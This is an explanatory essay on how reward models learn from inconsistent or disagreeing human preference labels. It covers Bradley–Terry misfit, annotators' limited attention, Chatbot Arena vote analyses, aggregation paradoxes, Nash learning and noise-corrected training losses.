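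Suppose annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 88% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. All three majorities agree with the order A, B, C. But the log odds are 0.4, 2.0 and 0.4, and around the cycle they give

0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0

The last term is negative because the cycle runs from C back to A. No three rewards produce these rates, since rewards that fit the first two would imply that annotators choose A over C 92% of the time.

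This failure is milder than a cycle of preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) distinguishes three levels of consistency when A beats B and B beats C. The weak condition requires only that A doesn't lose to C. The moderate condition requires A's win rate against C to be at least as high as the lower of the other two win rates, and the strong condition requires it to be at least as high as the higher one. Bradley–Terry choices satisfy all three conditions, but the choices in the example fail the strong one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous language models, also violate the stronger conditions, even though one model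 beats every other.

People can have a reward function even if their choices fail the cycle test. In the earlier example of labels flipped at random, the annotators had Bradley–Terry rewards, but no reward fitted the recorded choices exactly because the model of choice didn't account for their misclicks.

Passing the test doesn't show that the reward is right, either. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an invented example with three policies for a robot. The first earns 1 on 30% of attempts and nothing otherwise, the second earns 1 on 70% and nothing otherwise, and the third averages 0.85. The third is the best on average, but the Bradley–Terry ranking puts the second one first, however much data there is. If the third policy earns 0.85 every time, the second beats it on 70% of attempts. In this case the log odds, leaving out ties, sum to exactly zero, so the comparisons pass the test. The ranking should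 depend on how much better one policy does than another, but the comparisons record only how often it does better.

Many datasets leave little to test. If annotators see only one pair of responses per prompt, the data contain no cycles, so some reward will always fit. If annotators have compared only some of the pairs, checking every group of three can miss an inconsistency. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six options in which every triangle sums to zero but the loop through all six does not. If people have compared every pair, checking triangles is always enough.

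The way a developer builds a dataset can also guarantee a fit. Pukdee and colleagues consider data in which the preferred response to a prompt is drawn from one source, such as a strong language model, and the rejected response is drawn independently from another, such as a weak one. A Bradley–Terry reward always fits such data, even if no one has judged the responses. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the first source's probability of producing it divided by the second's. If someone instead writes each preferred response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the model may not fit.

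### What training returns

Pukdee and colleagues also prove what a developer gets when no reward fits. Suppose people choose A over B with probability p, and the reward model predicts q. The misfit for that pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. With unlimited data, training returns the reward with the lowest average misfit, and each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. If an exact fit exists, these proportions don't matter, because the misfit can be zero on every pair at once. Otherwise, the reward model has to get some pairs wrong, and it will tend to get the rare ones wrong.

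The researchers tested this in a simulation with 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry choices so that no reward function fitted them exactly but the closest fit stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores approached this closest fit for both sets of choices. The average error in the predicted choice rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the original choices, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered ones. Some error would remain for the altered choices even with unlimited data, because no reward function fits them exactly.

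#### A fit that reverses the ranking

Xing shows that the closest fit can put the options in the wrong order. Suppose annotators would give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0 after taking in everything relevant. These are the true rewards. The annotators' actual choices are the ones described above, so every majority favours the better option.

When log odds are small, minimising the average misfit is nearly the same as minimising the squared errors in the log odds, which we can do by hand. Set r(C) to 0. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the quantity to minimise is

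(r(A) − r(B) − 0.4)² + (r(A) − 0.4)² + (r(B) − 2.0)²

Setting its derivatives to zero gives two equations:

2r(A) − r(B) = 0.8

2r(B) − r(A) = 1.6

The solution is about 1.07 for A and 1.33 for B, so the fitted model ranks B first. Log odds of 2.0 are not really small enough for the approximation, but solving the exact equations gives the same order, with 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The exact fit predicts that annotators will choose B over A 53% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time.

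The reversal happens because the comparisons with C pull A's reward down towards 0.4 and B's up towards 2.0, outweighing the direct comparisons, which favour A. These least-squares fits show that a developer who collected different comparisons from the same annotators would get a different reward function.

| Comparisons collected | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
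| All three pairs equally often | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0 | B |
| A–B four times as often as each other pair | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0 | A |
| Only A–B and B–C | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 | A |
| Only A–B and A–C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | A, with B and C tied |
| Only A–C and B–C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | B, by a wide margin |

The reward functions in the last three rows fit their data perfectly, because leaving out one pair removes the only cycle. A developer who saw just one of these datasets would have no reason to suspect a problem.

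This suggests asking directly about the pairs that matter most. Collecting every comparison equally often doesn't always work, as the first row shows. Okahara and colleagues point out that when judges give numerical scores, a complete and balanced set of comparisons at least gives the closest fit a clear meaning, but this doesn't carry over to win-or-lose choices.

#### Training without a separate reward model

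Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO also returns a closest fit, weighted by how often each pair appears. DPO can go wrong even when people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because the language model may be unable to represent the rewards behind those choices.

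Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third, the first usually wins, so DPO training raises the number. This lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best of the three, and the trained model earns less reward on average than the original. A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but far fewer than there are possible prompts and responses. They propose changing DPO by adding extra variables during training, and report that this version consistently matched people's preferences better than DPO in their tests on language models.

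### Uneven attention

Xing's explanation for choices like those in the A, B, C example is that people notice some differences more easily than others. In this model,

log odds of A over B = default + attention × (R(A) − R(B))

where R is the true reward. Attention is a number for each pair, zero or higher, that measures how strongly the difference in reward affects the choice. The default covers everything that affects the choice regardless of reward, such as a habit of picking the first answer. The example has no defaults. Attention is 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2.0 for B and C, which gives log odds of

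0.4 × 1 = 0.4, 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 2.0 × 1 = 2.0

This might happen with three answers about the safe dose of a painkiller. C states the wrong dose. B is almost the same text with the right dose, so the error stands out when an annotator reads the two together. A is a longer answer, organised differently, with the right dose and a useful warning about alcohol. An annotator comparing A with C may never notice that the doses differ, in which case the largest difference in reward has the least effect on the annotator's choice per unit of reward.

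The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as far as it seems worth the effort. Xing presents the equation as motivated by the theory, though not derived from it in general.

Limited attention does no harm if it is the same for every pair, because it only rescales the rewards. Defaults can be harder to detect. If annotators have a fixed bias toward concise answers, each answer in effect gets a bonus for concision. The log odds still sum to zero around every cycle, so the cycle test does not detect the bias. The fitted reward is the true reward, scaled by attention, plus the bonus. Suppose attention is 0.5, and A's true reward is 1 higher than B's but its bonus is 0.8 lower. The log odds of choosing A are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so annotators choose the worse answer 57% of the time.

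### Close options and hidden differences

An even split between two answers can mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better but annotators can't easily see why. Xing distinguishes these cases as close options and hidden differences. The Bradley–Terry model treats both as a reward gap near zero. This mistake is most serious when the difference is hidden, for example when a fluent answer contains a subtle but dangerous error.

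Choice rates can't distinguish the two cases. If annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A may be better by 1 with attention of 0.4, or better by 10 with attention of 0.04. The answers may also be equally good, with a default of 0.4 in A's favour. B may even be better by 1, if attention is 0.4 and the default is 0.8. Xing proves that, whatever the choice rates across a dataset, any rewards and levels of attention can be made to fit them with suitable defaults. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any rewards whose order agrees with the majorities will still fit, given suitable levels of attention. For example, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would explain the choices between A, B and C as well as 2, 1 and 0 do.

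The ambiguity resembles the one that Armstrong and Mindermann found, but it arises with much less freedom in how people choose. It also affects the interpretation of the finding that people waver on close calls, because Boerstler and colleagues inferred closeness from participants' choices. A choice between very different options would also have looked close if participants often overlooked the difference. That is less likely for kidney patients, whose few features were on the screen, than for long chatbot answers. In the case of the dying father, the annotator's choices may split evenly because the two answers are equally good, or because the better one depends on how the father would react, which neither answer describes.

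There is some evidence that annotators miss a great deal. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the page showed them the response they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They noticed in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never noticed. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, so the test measured memory as well as attention. People may also have missed swaps mostly between responses they cared little about. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators had trouble spotting contradictions and subtle biases in AI answers, and that fluent, well-structured answers encouraged them to fill in gaps or explain away problems.

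#### How many labels low attention requires

More labels help only if people pay some attention to the difference. Suppose an observer wants to know whether A is better than B by a given gap or worse by the same gap. There are no defaults, and the observer knows the level of attention. Xing proves that to keep the chance of a wrong answer at or below α, the observer needs at least

4(1 − 2α)² / (attention² × gap²)

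labels. For a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, this is 4 labels if attention is 1, but 324 if attention is 0.1 and 32,400 if it is 0.01. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough. These are minimums, and a simple majority vote would need about three times as many.

The number of labels needed to detect a difference depends only on the product of attention and gap, so a large hidden difference takes as many labels to detect as a small visible one. But a developer can reduce the number needed for a hidden difference by helping annotators notice it. Because the number of labels needed falls with the square of attention, doubling attention helps as much as collecting four times as many labels. When the product is small, a hundred labels at attention 0.1 are about as informative as one label at attention 1. Xing therefore suggests that helping annotators see important differences may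 do more good than collecting more of their judgments. Other measurements, such as response times, might also help show which comparisons were close and which had hidden differences.

The bound also assumes no defaults. With an unknown default in favour of B, more labels would make the observer more confident, possibly in the wrong answer.

### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Xing tested whether any set of scores could fit the votes. He started with 57,477 comparisons among 64 models, then removed ties, pairs with fewer than 100 votes and models not connected to the main group, leaving 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

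The analysis used a method from Jiang and colleagues to split the log odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. The size of each part is its sum of squares, weighted by the number of votes, and the two sizes add up to the total. The cyclic part is 31% of the total in the A, B, C example and 4.2% in the Arena votes.

Some cyclic remainder would appear by chance in any finite set of votes, even if scores explained people's choices perfectly. To estimate how much, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate 2,000 sets of votes of the same size. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and reached the observed level in only 0.8% of them (p = 0.008). The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200, but it weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side.

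The votes probably don't fit any set of scores exactly, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin toss. Xing estimates the loss at 0.0013 bits after subtracting what chance would produce. In the A, B, C example, the exact fit loses about 0.06 bits per comparison, more than forty times Xing's estimate. Reversals like the one in that example are possible in principle, but the Arena data give no evidence that they are common.

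The cyclic part may also come from pooling votes across many people and prompts, which has nothing to do with attention. Pooled votes can fail the test even if every individual choice follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half of the users give three models rewards of 2, 0 and 0, and the other half give them 2, 2 and 0. Together, they choose the first model over the second 69% of the time, and the second over the third 69% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry model fit the pooled choices exactly, they would choose the first over the third 83% of the time, but they do so 88% of the time. Pooling can even produce a cycle in the majority preferences.

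Xing acknowledges this problem and notes that the platform, not the researcher, selected the pairs. Splitting the votes by topic gave mixed support to the attention account. The excess over chance was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer takes effort, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). There was no excess for mathematical prompts, where judging an answer presumably takes effort too.

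A much larger analysis points to another explanation. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models and found that when two models are closely related, the higher-scoring one wins more often than the scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%. Relative to unrelated pairs, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predict between versions of the same model, and 1.26 times as large between different sizes in one generation.

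Bakshi and colleagues suggest that related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, which cancel out, so the vote depends on the few details that differ. They argue that limited attention would instead make people less decisive about related models, because they are harder to tell apart. This counts against one version of the attention account, but Xing's equation doesn't specify which pairs get more attention. Similar wording might make a difference easier to spot, as in the painkiller example. Since suitable levels of attention can fit almost any pattern of votes, votes alone are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

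These failures hardly affect how models rank. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for family relationships, no model moved by more than 3 places. The scores are misleading mainly about the odds that one model beats another in the same family, which matter to a developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. A few hundred votes directly comparing the two versions would give a more accurate answer than any number of votes comparing them with other models.

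It is less clear whether reward models have the same problem. An Arena score averages a model's performance over many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, so reward models would not have any part of the misfit that comes from pooling prompts. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the effect in human comparisons of text summaries. When both summaries came from the same model, the log odds were 1.17 times as large as expected, but the effect was not clear in the training data alone.

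## Combining judges who disagree

Pooling judgments can make people look inconsistent even when each person is consistent. Suppose three annotators rank the three answers about the dying father. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each would give the same ranking every time. But two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

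Reward models are normally trained on pooled choices like these, with no record of who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", which covers anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity, income or instructions.

### The Borda count

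Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of rivals each option beats. The result holds for Bradley–Terry training with unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each option as it actually gets. If the prediction for an option were too low, raising its reward would improve the fit. A higher reward means a better predicted chance of winning against every rival, so the options with the most wins get the highest rewards.

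*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example where this ranking differs from the majority's. In it, 60% of people rank three options A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. An option gets one point for each rival that a person ranks below it.

| Option | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
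| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Most people prefer A to B, but B has the higher Borda score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices gives rewards of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, but only 40% do. The reversal that Xing attributes to uneven attention arises in the same way, since B wins more comparisons there too.

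Nobody ranks C first, but A would win if C were left out of the data. Opinions differ on whether this is a defect. Barbaro and Kurella point out that C's position may show how strongly the judges prefer one option to another. The minority put C between B and A, which suggests that they prefer B to A quite strongly, while the majority put nothing between the two. But this evidence depends on which other options are included. If a developer added several poor answers that the majority ranked between A and B, the same reasoning would favour A.

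Borda counts can also reward annotators who understand the system for lying about how they rank the answers below their favourite. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2.

When some options appear more often than others, wins against the common ones count for more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small change in how often one response appears changes which response ranks first. Half of the users give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. Training ranks it first if the third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, but puts the first response on top if that share is 4%. More data wouldn't help, because the example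 already assumes an unlimited amount.

They also looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group liked each answer option, then calculated Borda rankings for different mixes of comparisons. Changing the mix could change the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. In half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling weight between options was enough to change the ranking. These results were calculated from estimated rewards, not from comparisons people actually made, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

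### Mild majorities and intense minorities

Even with only two options, pooled choices can favour the one that does less good overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they prefer information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, or other content. Most users come from richer families and prefer the other content.

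To put numbers on this, suppose that 80% of users are richer and lose 1 unit of reward if they see the grant information, while the other 20% gain 10. On average, showing it is worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

But if everyone chooses without error, 80% of the labels favour the other content, and the fitted reward puts it ahead by about 1.4. If the poorer students gained only 0.1, showing the information would do harm on average (−0.78), but the labels would be the same. A student who stands to lose a college place and one who is mildly curious each supply one label. As with a single judge who never errs, the choices contain no information about how strong each preference is.

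Training can also go wrong when the majority and the average reward agree. In the 60/40 example, suppose the majority's rewards for A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, and the minority's are 0, 2 and 1, so the average rewards are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. Most people choose the option with the higher average reward in every pair, but training still puts B ahead of A.

Pooling is safer when the disagreement resembles random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because people disagree much more about the grant information than about the other content.

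Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to annotators. In a dataset of comparisons that Anthropic released, annotators judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and half by which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time, the model trained on harmlessness 4%, and the combined model 25%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, with an accuracy of about 50%, compared with 68% for the combined model.

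The researchers also trained reward models that output a range of rewards for each response instead of one number. In one version of these models, the response itself accounted for 77–89% of the variation in reward on either half of the data, but only 53% on the combined data. The drop correctly indicated that something other than the response was affecting the judgments. Scoring responses by the low end of the range reduced the preference for harmful responses to 13% in the best case, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. Developers can use wide ranges to find where judgments conflict, but someone has to read the examples to learn why.

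### How often majorities form cycles

The rankings in the 60/40 example contain no cycle, so a developer who knew the majorities could write a reward function that agreed with all of them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when such a function exists. They require only that the option the majority prefers in each pair has the higher reward. This requirement is much weaker than the log-odds cycle test, which also constrains the size of each majority.

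They prove that, ties aside, such a reward function exists if and only if the majorities contain no Condorcet cycle. A cycle also rules one out for a single annotator's choices. If there is no cycle, one option beats all the others and gets the highest reward. The next-highest reward goes to the option that beats all the rest, and so on. Bradley–Terry training can still fail to find this reward function, as Liu, Long and colleagues show with the same 60/40 pattern.

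They then argue that cycles are almost unavoidable when there are many responses. In the simplest version of their model, each judge ranks all the responses in a random order. With three judges and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least

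1 − (17/18)¹⁰ = 0.44

With 300 responses, the same calculation gives 99.7%. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that for any panel of three or more judges, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

Completely random rankings are unrealistic, but the result extends to the Luce model, in which better responses tend to rank higher. Each response has a positive weight. A judge picks the top response with probability proportional to its weight, then repeats this with the remaining responses. Cycles still become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, provided the weights stay between two fixed limits.

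I don't think this shows what the paper's title suggests, and the model itself supplies the reason.

Under the Luce model, the chance that a judge ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the reward, so a reward function would fit perfectly if the developer could ask everyone. The cycles appear because a fixed panel votes on more and more responses, many of them nearly tied, and a small panel often favors the lower-weight response in a near tie by chance. More judges would remove the cycles for any given set of responses with distinct weights.

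Evidence from elections also counts against the random-ranking assumption. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which about 424,000 people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converted the ratings into rankings. They found no overall cycle in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented voters. Of 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates, only 5 were cyclic. If large electorates ranked options at random, about 9% of the groups would be, or roughly 700. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* also reports that samples from German, French and American election surveys rarely contain cycles.

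Barbaro and Kurella's explanation is that voters' rankings have a common structure. People tend to prefer parties close to their own position, so they seldom rank a centrist party below both its left-wing and right-wing rivals. In most of the elections, describing people's ratings took two or three dimensions, so voters can share this structure without all judging parties along a single dimension.

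Other kinds of data contain more cycles. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) examined pooled judgments of search results. When workers had to choose one of two documents, the judgments were consistent in 96% of groups of three, but when they could also call a tie, only 75% were consistent. Even a rate of 96% would usually rule out a perfect reward function, because a set of 12 documents contains 220 groups of three, and about nine of those would be inconsistent. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found an option that beat all others in 86% of its rankings, but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. Many of the "voters" in that collection are things like race results and daily music charts, so it isn't good evidence about how people disagree.

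Cycles are probably more common among chatbot answers than in elections, because answers differ in length, tone, accuracy and candour, and can far outnumber parties. They are probably still less common than in random rankings, because people largely agree that some answers are bad. There seem to be no comparable counts for chatbot answers, partly because annotators rarely compare every pair in a large set.

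### Nash learning from human feedback

If no reward function can represent the majority preferences, a developer can do without one. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, trains a network to predict how often people will prefer one response to another. The network can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, including cycles.

The developer then sets up a game between two language models. Both respond to the same prompt, and the model whose response is preferred wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can win more often by changing only its own policy. Because the game is symmetric, no rival policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

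In the 60/40 example, the solution is to always give answer A, since it beats each of the others 60% of the time. Adding or removing C makes no difference. For the three annotators with cyclic majorities, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, because any policy that favoured one answer would lose to the answer that beats that one.

Liu, Long and colleagues argue that Nash learning could also preserve minority views. They prove that, without ties and with a negligible penalty for moving away from the original model, the method settles on a single response if and only if that response beats all the others. Otherwise it keeps a mixture. Under their random-ranking models, the chance that one response beats all the others approaches zero as the number of responses grows, so they expect mixtures to be the normal outcome. But in the election results, virtually every election had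 an overall winner. If preferences between chatbot answers follow the same pattern, Nash learning would usually settle on the majority's favourite and would not preserve minority views.

A mixture is also of limited use to someone who needs a particular answer. The daughter would get one of the three answers at random, regardless of her family's situation.

The method doesn't recover a reward either. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 90% and C to A 70%. The equilibrium gives A 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. A gets the largest share even though most people prefer C to A, because B beats C so often. These shares describe a mix that none of the three responses would beat more than half the time, and adding a fourth response could change them all. They don't measure how good each response is. The method also counts choices in the same way as before, so in the Pell Grant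 case it would still leave out the grant information.

### Knowing who gave which answer

Random error reveals the size of one judge's preferences, but it isn't enough when the judges are anonymous. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B with a reward gap of 1, and 20% prefer B with a gap of 10. If they all choose with Bradley–Terry noise, A wins about 58% of the time, even though B's average reward is higher by 1.2. A would win just as often if everyone preferred it with a gap of 0.34. Shirali and colleagues prove in general that anonymous comparisons can't determine which option has the higher average reward.

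Shirali and colleagues use the average because people's choices determine each group's rewards only up to an added constant. A rule such as "help the group with the lowest reward" would therefore depend on arbitrary numbers, since adding 10 to one group's rewards would change who counted as worst off. The same change would raise every option's average equally, so the options would stay in the same order. Weighted averages also preserve the order, but Shirali and colleagues think that counting some people more than others needs a strong justification.

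A developer can estimate how much annotators differ just by knowing which choices came from the same person. Suppose annotators choose response A over response B 60% of the time. If everyone has a 60% chance of choosing A, a person asked twice will choose it both times in 36% of cases. If 60% of people always choose A and the rest never do, the figure is 60%. Shirali and colleagues estimate these figures without asking anyone the same question twice, by training a model on pairs of different comparisons made by the same person. The estimates let them approximately correct for some of the effect of disagreement in DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons.

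One way to recover the average exactly is to collect a label from every group on every comparison and use only the comparisons where all groups agree. This still accounts for the minority's preferences because of how Bradley–Terry probabilities multiply. For example, suppose there are two equally large groups. One has a gap of 3 in favour of A and chooses A 95% of the time, while the other has a gap of 1 in favour of B and chooses A 27% of the time.

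Both choose A: 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256

Both choose B: 0.047 × 0.731 = 0.035

The odds are 7.4 to 1, so the log odds are 2, which is the sum of the two gaps (3 − 1). Dividing by the number of groups gives the correct average, 1. Pooling the same labels anonymously would give a 61% win rate for A and a gap of only 0.45.

Requiring agreement discards 71% of the comparisons in this example. With ten groups that were each evenly divided, all ten would agree on only 1 comparison in 512, and each comparison would need ten labels. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three groups, any method that trains the language model directly must discard every comparison with a disagreement to reach the right answer. Hard cases lose the largest share of their comparisons, because disagreement is most common there.

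A developer can use all the labels by training a separate reward model for each group and averaging their outputs. But this requires enough data from every group, and the developer has to train and store several models.

Shirali and colleagues tested the agreement method with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on pooled labels matched the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for those trained on unanimous labels. The simulation drew labels for each pair repeatedly until the three groups agreed, so it shows the benefit of unanimous labels but leaves out most of the cost of collecting them.

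All these methods assume that a unit of reward means the same thing in every group. The Bradley–Terry model sets that unit by how often people err, so a group that answers carelessly will seem to have weaker preferences. And if people make no random errors, as in the Pell Grant example, separate models for richer and poorer students would show that the groups disagree but not that one has much more at stake.

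### Disagreement as noise or as information

In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe two common ways to model annotators who disagree. One gives all annotators the same reward function but lets their reliability vary, using a different noise level for each annotator in the Bradley–Terry formula. The other gives each person or group a separate reward function, sometimes based on background information about them.

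The reliability model treats disagreement as noise, which makes sense when there is a right answer. If some annotators prefer the response that names the wrong South African president, a developer should discount their labels, not train a separate model for them. Pooling also makes better use of scarce data, since everyone's labels help estimate the same rewards. Some standards should probably apply to everyone. Shirali and colleagues accept that a shared notion of truth or safety may matter more than catering to individual preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

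But the reliability model implies that everyone, however careless, will choose the better option more than half the time. If some people reliably choose A and others reliably choose B, differences in reliability can't explain the disagreement. The kidney studies found this pattern, with participants splitting almost evenly on a pair even though most of them individually gave consistent answers. Treating such a split as noise would produce a reward gap near zero, which describes hardly any of the participants.

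Pooled training can also produce a compromise that few people want. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Pooled training ranks medium summaries first, although long and short ones both have a higher average reward. If users can say which length they want, there is no reason to average their preferences.

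Liu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is deciding whether to estimate an average reward, one for each subgroup, one for each person, or some aggregate that is robust to bad data. More labels don't settle this. In the case of the dying father, it would help to know why annotators chose as they did. If those who prefer B have seen relatives harmed by unwanted news, their disagreement points to a fact about the father that the system should ask his daughter about. If they overlooked that he has begun to ask questions, a clearer description of the case might persuade them to choose A.

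## Methods for learning from inconsistent labels

Labels don't show why people contradict themselves or one another, so any method that learns from contradictory labels has to add information, usually an assumption about how people err. If that assumption is wrong, the method can treat people's values as noise.

### Correcting for known error rates

In the simplest case, the developer knows how often labels are wrong. Suppose annotators label responses as good (1) or bad (0). They label a good response as bad with probability μ, and a bad response as good with probability ν. In training, the model receives a penalty for each prediction, called the loss. The loss should be ℓ₁ if the true label is 1 and ℓ₀ if it is 0, but a wrong label causes the other one to be applied.

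The developer can replace ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ with corrected losses, L₁ and L₀, that give the right penalty on average. A good response gets the label 1 with probability 1 − μ and the label 0 with probability μ, and similarly for a bad one, so the corrected losses must satisfy

(1 − μ)L₁ + μL₀ = ℓ₁

νL₁ + (1 − ν)L₀ = ℓ₀

The solution is

L₁ = ((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

L₀ = ((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁) / (1 − μ − ν)

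If 10% of labels are flipped at random, L₁ is 1.125ℓ₁ − 0.125ℓ₀. The recorded label's penalty gets a weight slightly above one, and a small part of the opposite label's penalty is subtracted, which cancels the effect of the flips on average. The same algebra works for comparisons, and in the earlier example of random flips it turns the recorded rate of 89% back into 99%.

This correction requires more data, because dividing by 1 − μ − ν also magnifies chance variation. For an evenly split pair, the developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels for the same precision if the flip rate is 10%, and 25 times as many if it is 40%. The assumed flip rate also has to be accurate. If the developer assumes 10% but the real flip rate is 8%, a true preference rate of 99% shows up in the data as 91%, and the correction raises it to 101%, which no reward gap can produce.

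Flip rates probably also differ between responses. Few annotators will miss that an assistant booked a meeting for 2 pm instead of 10 am, but many may miss a subtle error. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate a separate μ and ν for each response with the help of a few labels that the developer trusts. A network proposes the rates, and the algorithm uses them to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one:

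(label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

The algorithm then compares these estimates with the trusted labels and adjusts the rates until the two sets match as closely as possible. It measures the match with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set of points into another with the least total change. Here a change counts as large when two responses differ in meaning or in label, so the algorithm mostly matches labels on similar responses. Finally, it trains the reward model with the corrected loss.

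Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets of rated responses. They kept 5% of the labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with probabilities that varied from response to response. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative R² means the model predicted the labels less accurately than always guessing their average would.

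| Dataset | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

CleanRM had the highest R² and the lowest squared error of 21 methods on all three datasets, though several others had a lower average absolute error. Estimating separate flip rates made a large difference, since R² on HelpSteer was only 0.10 with a single rate for all responses.

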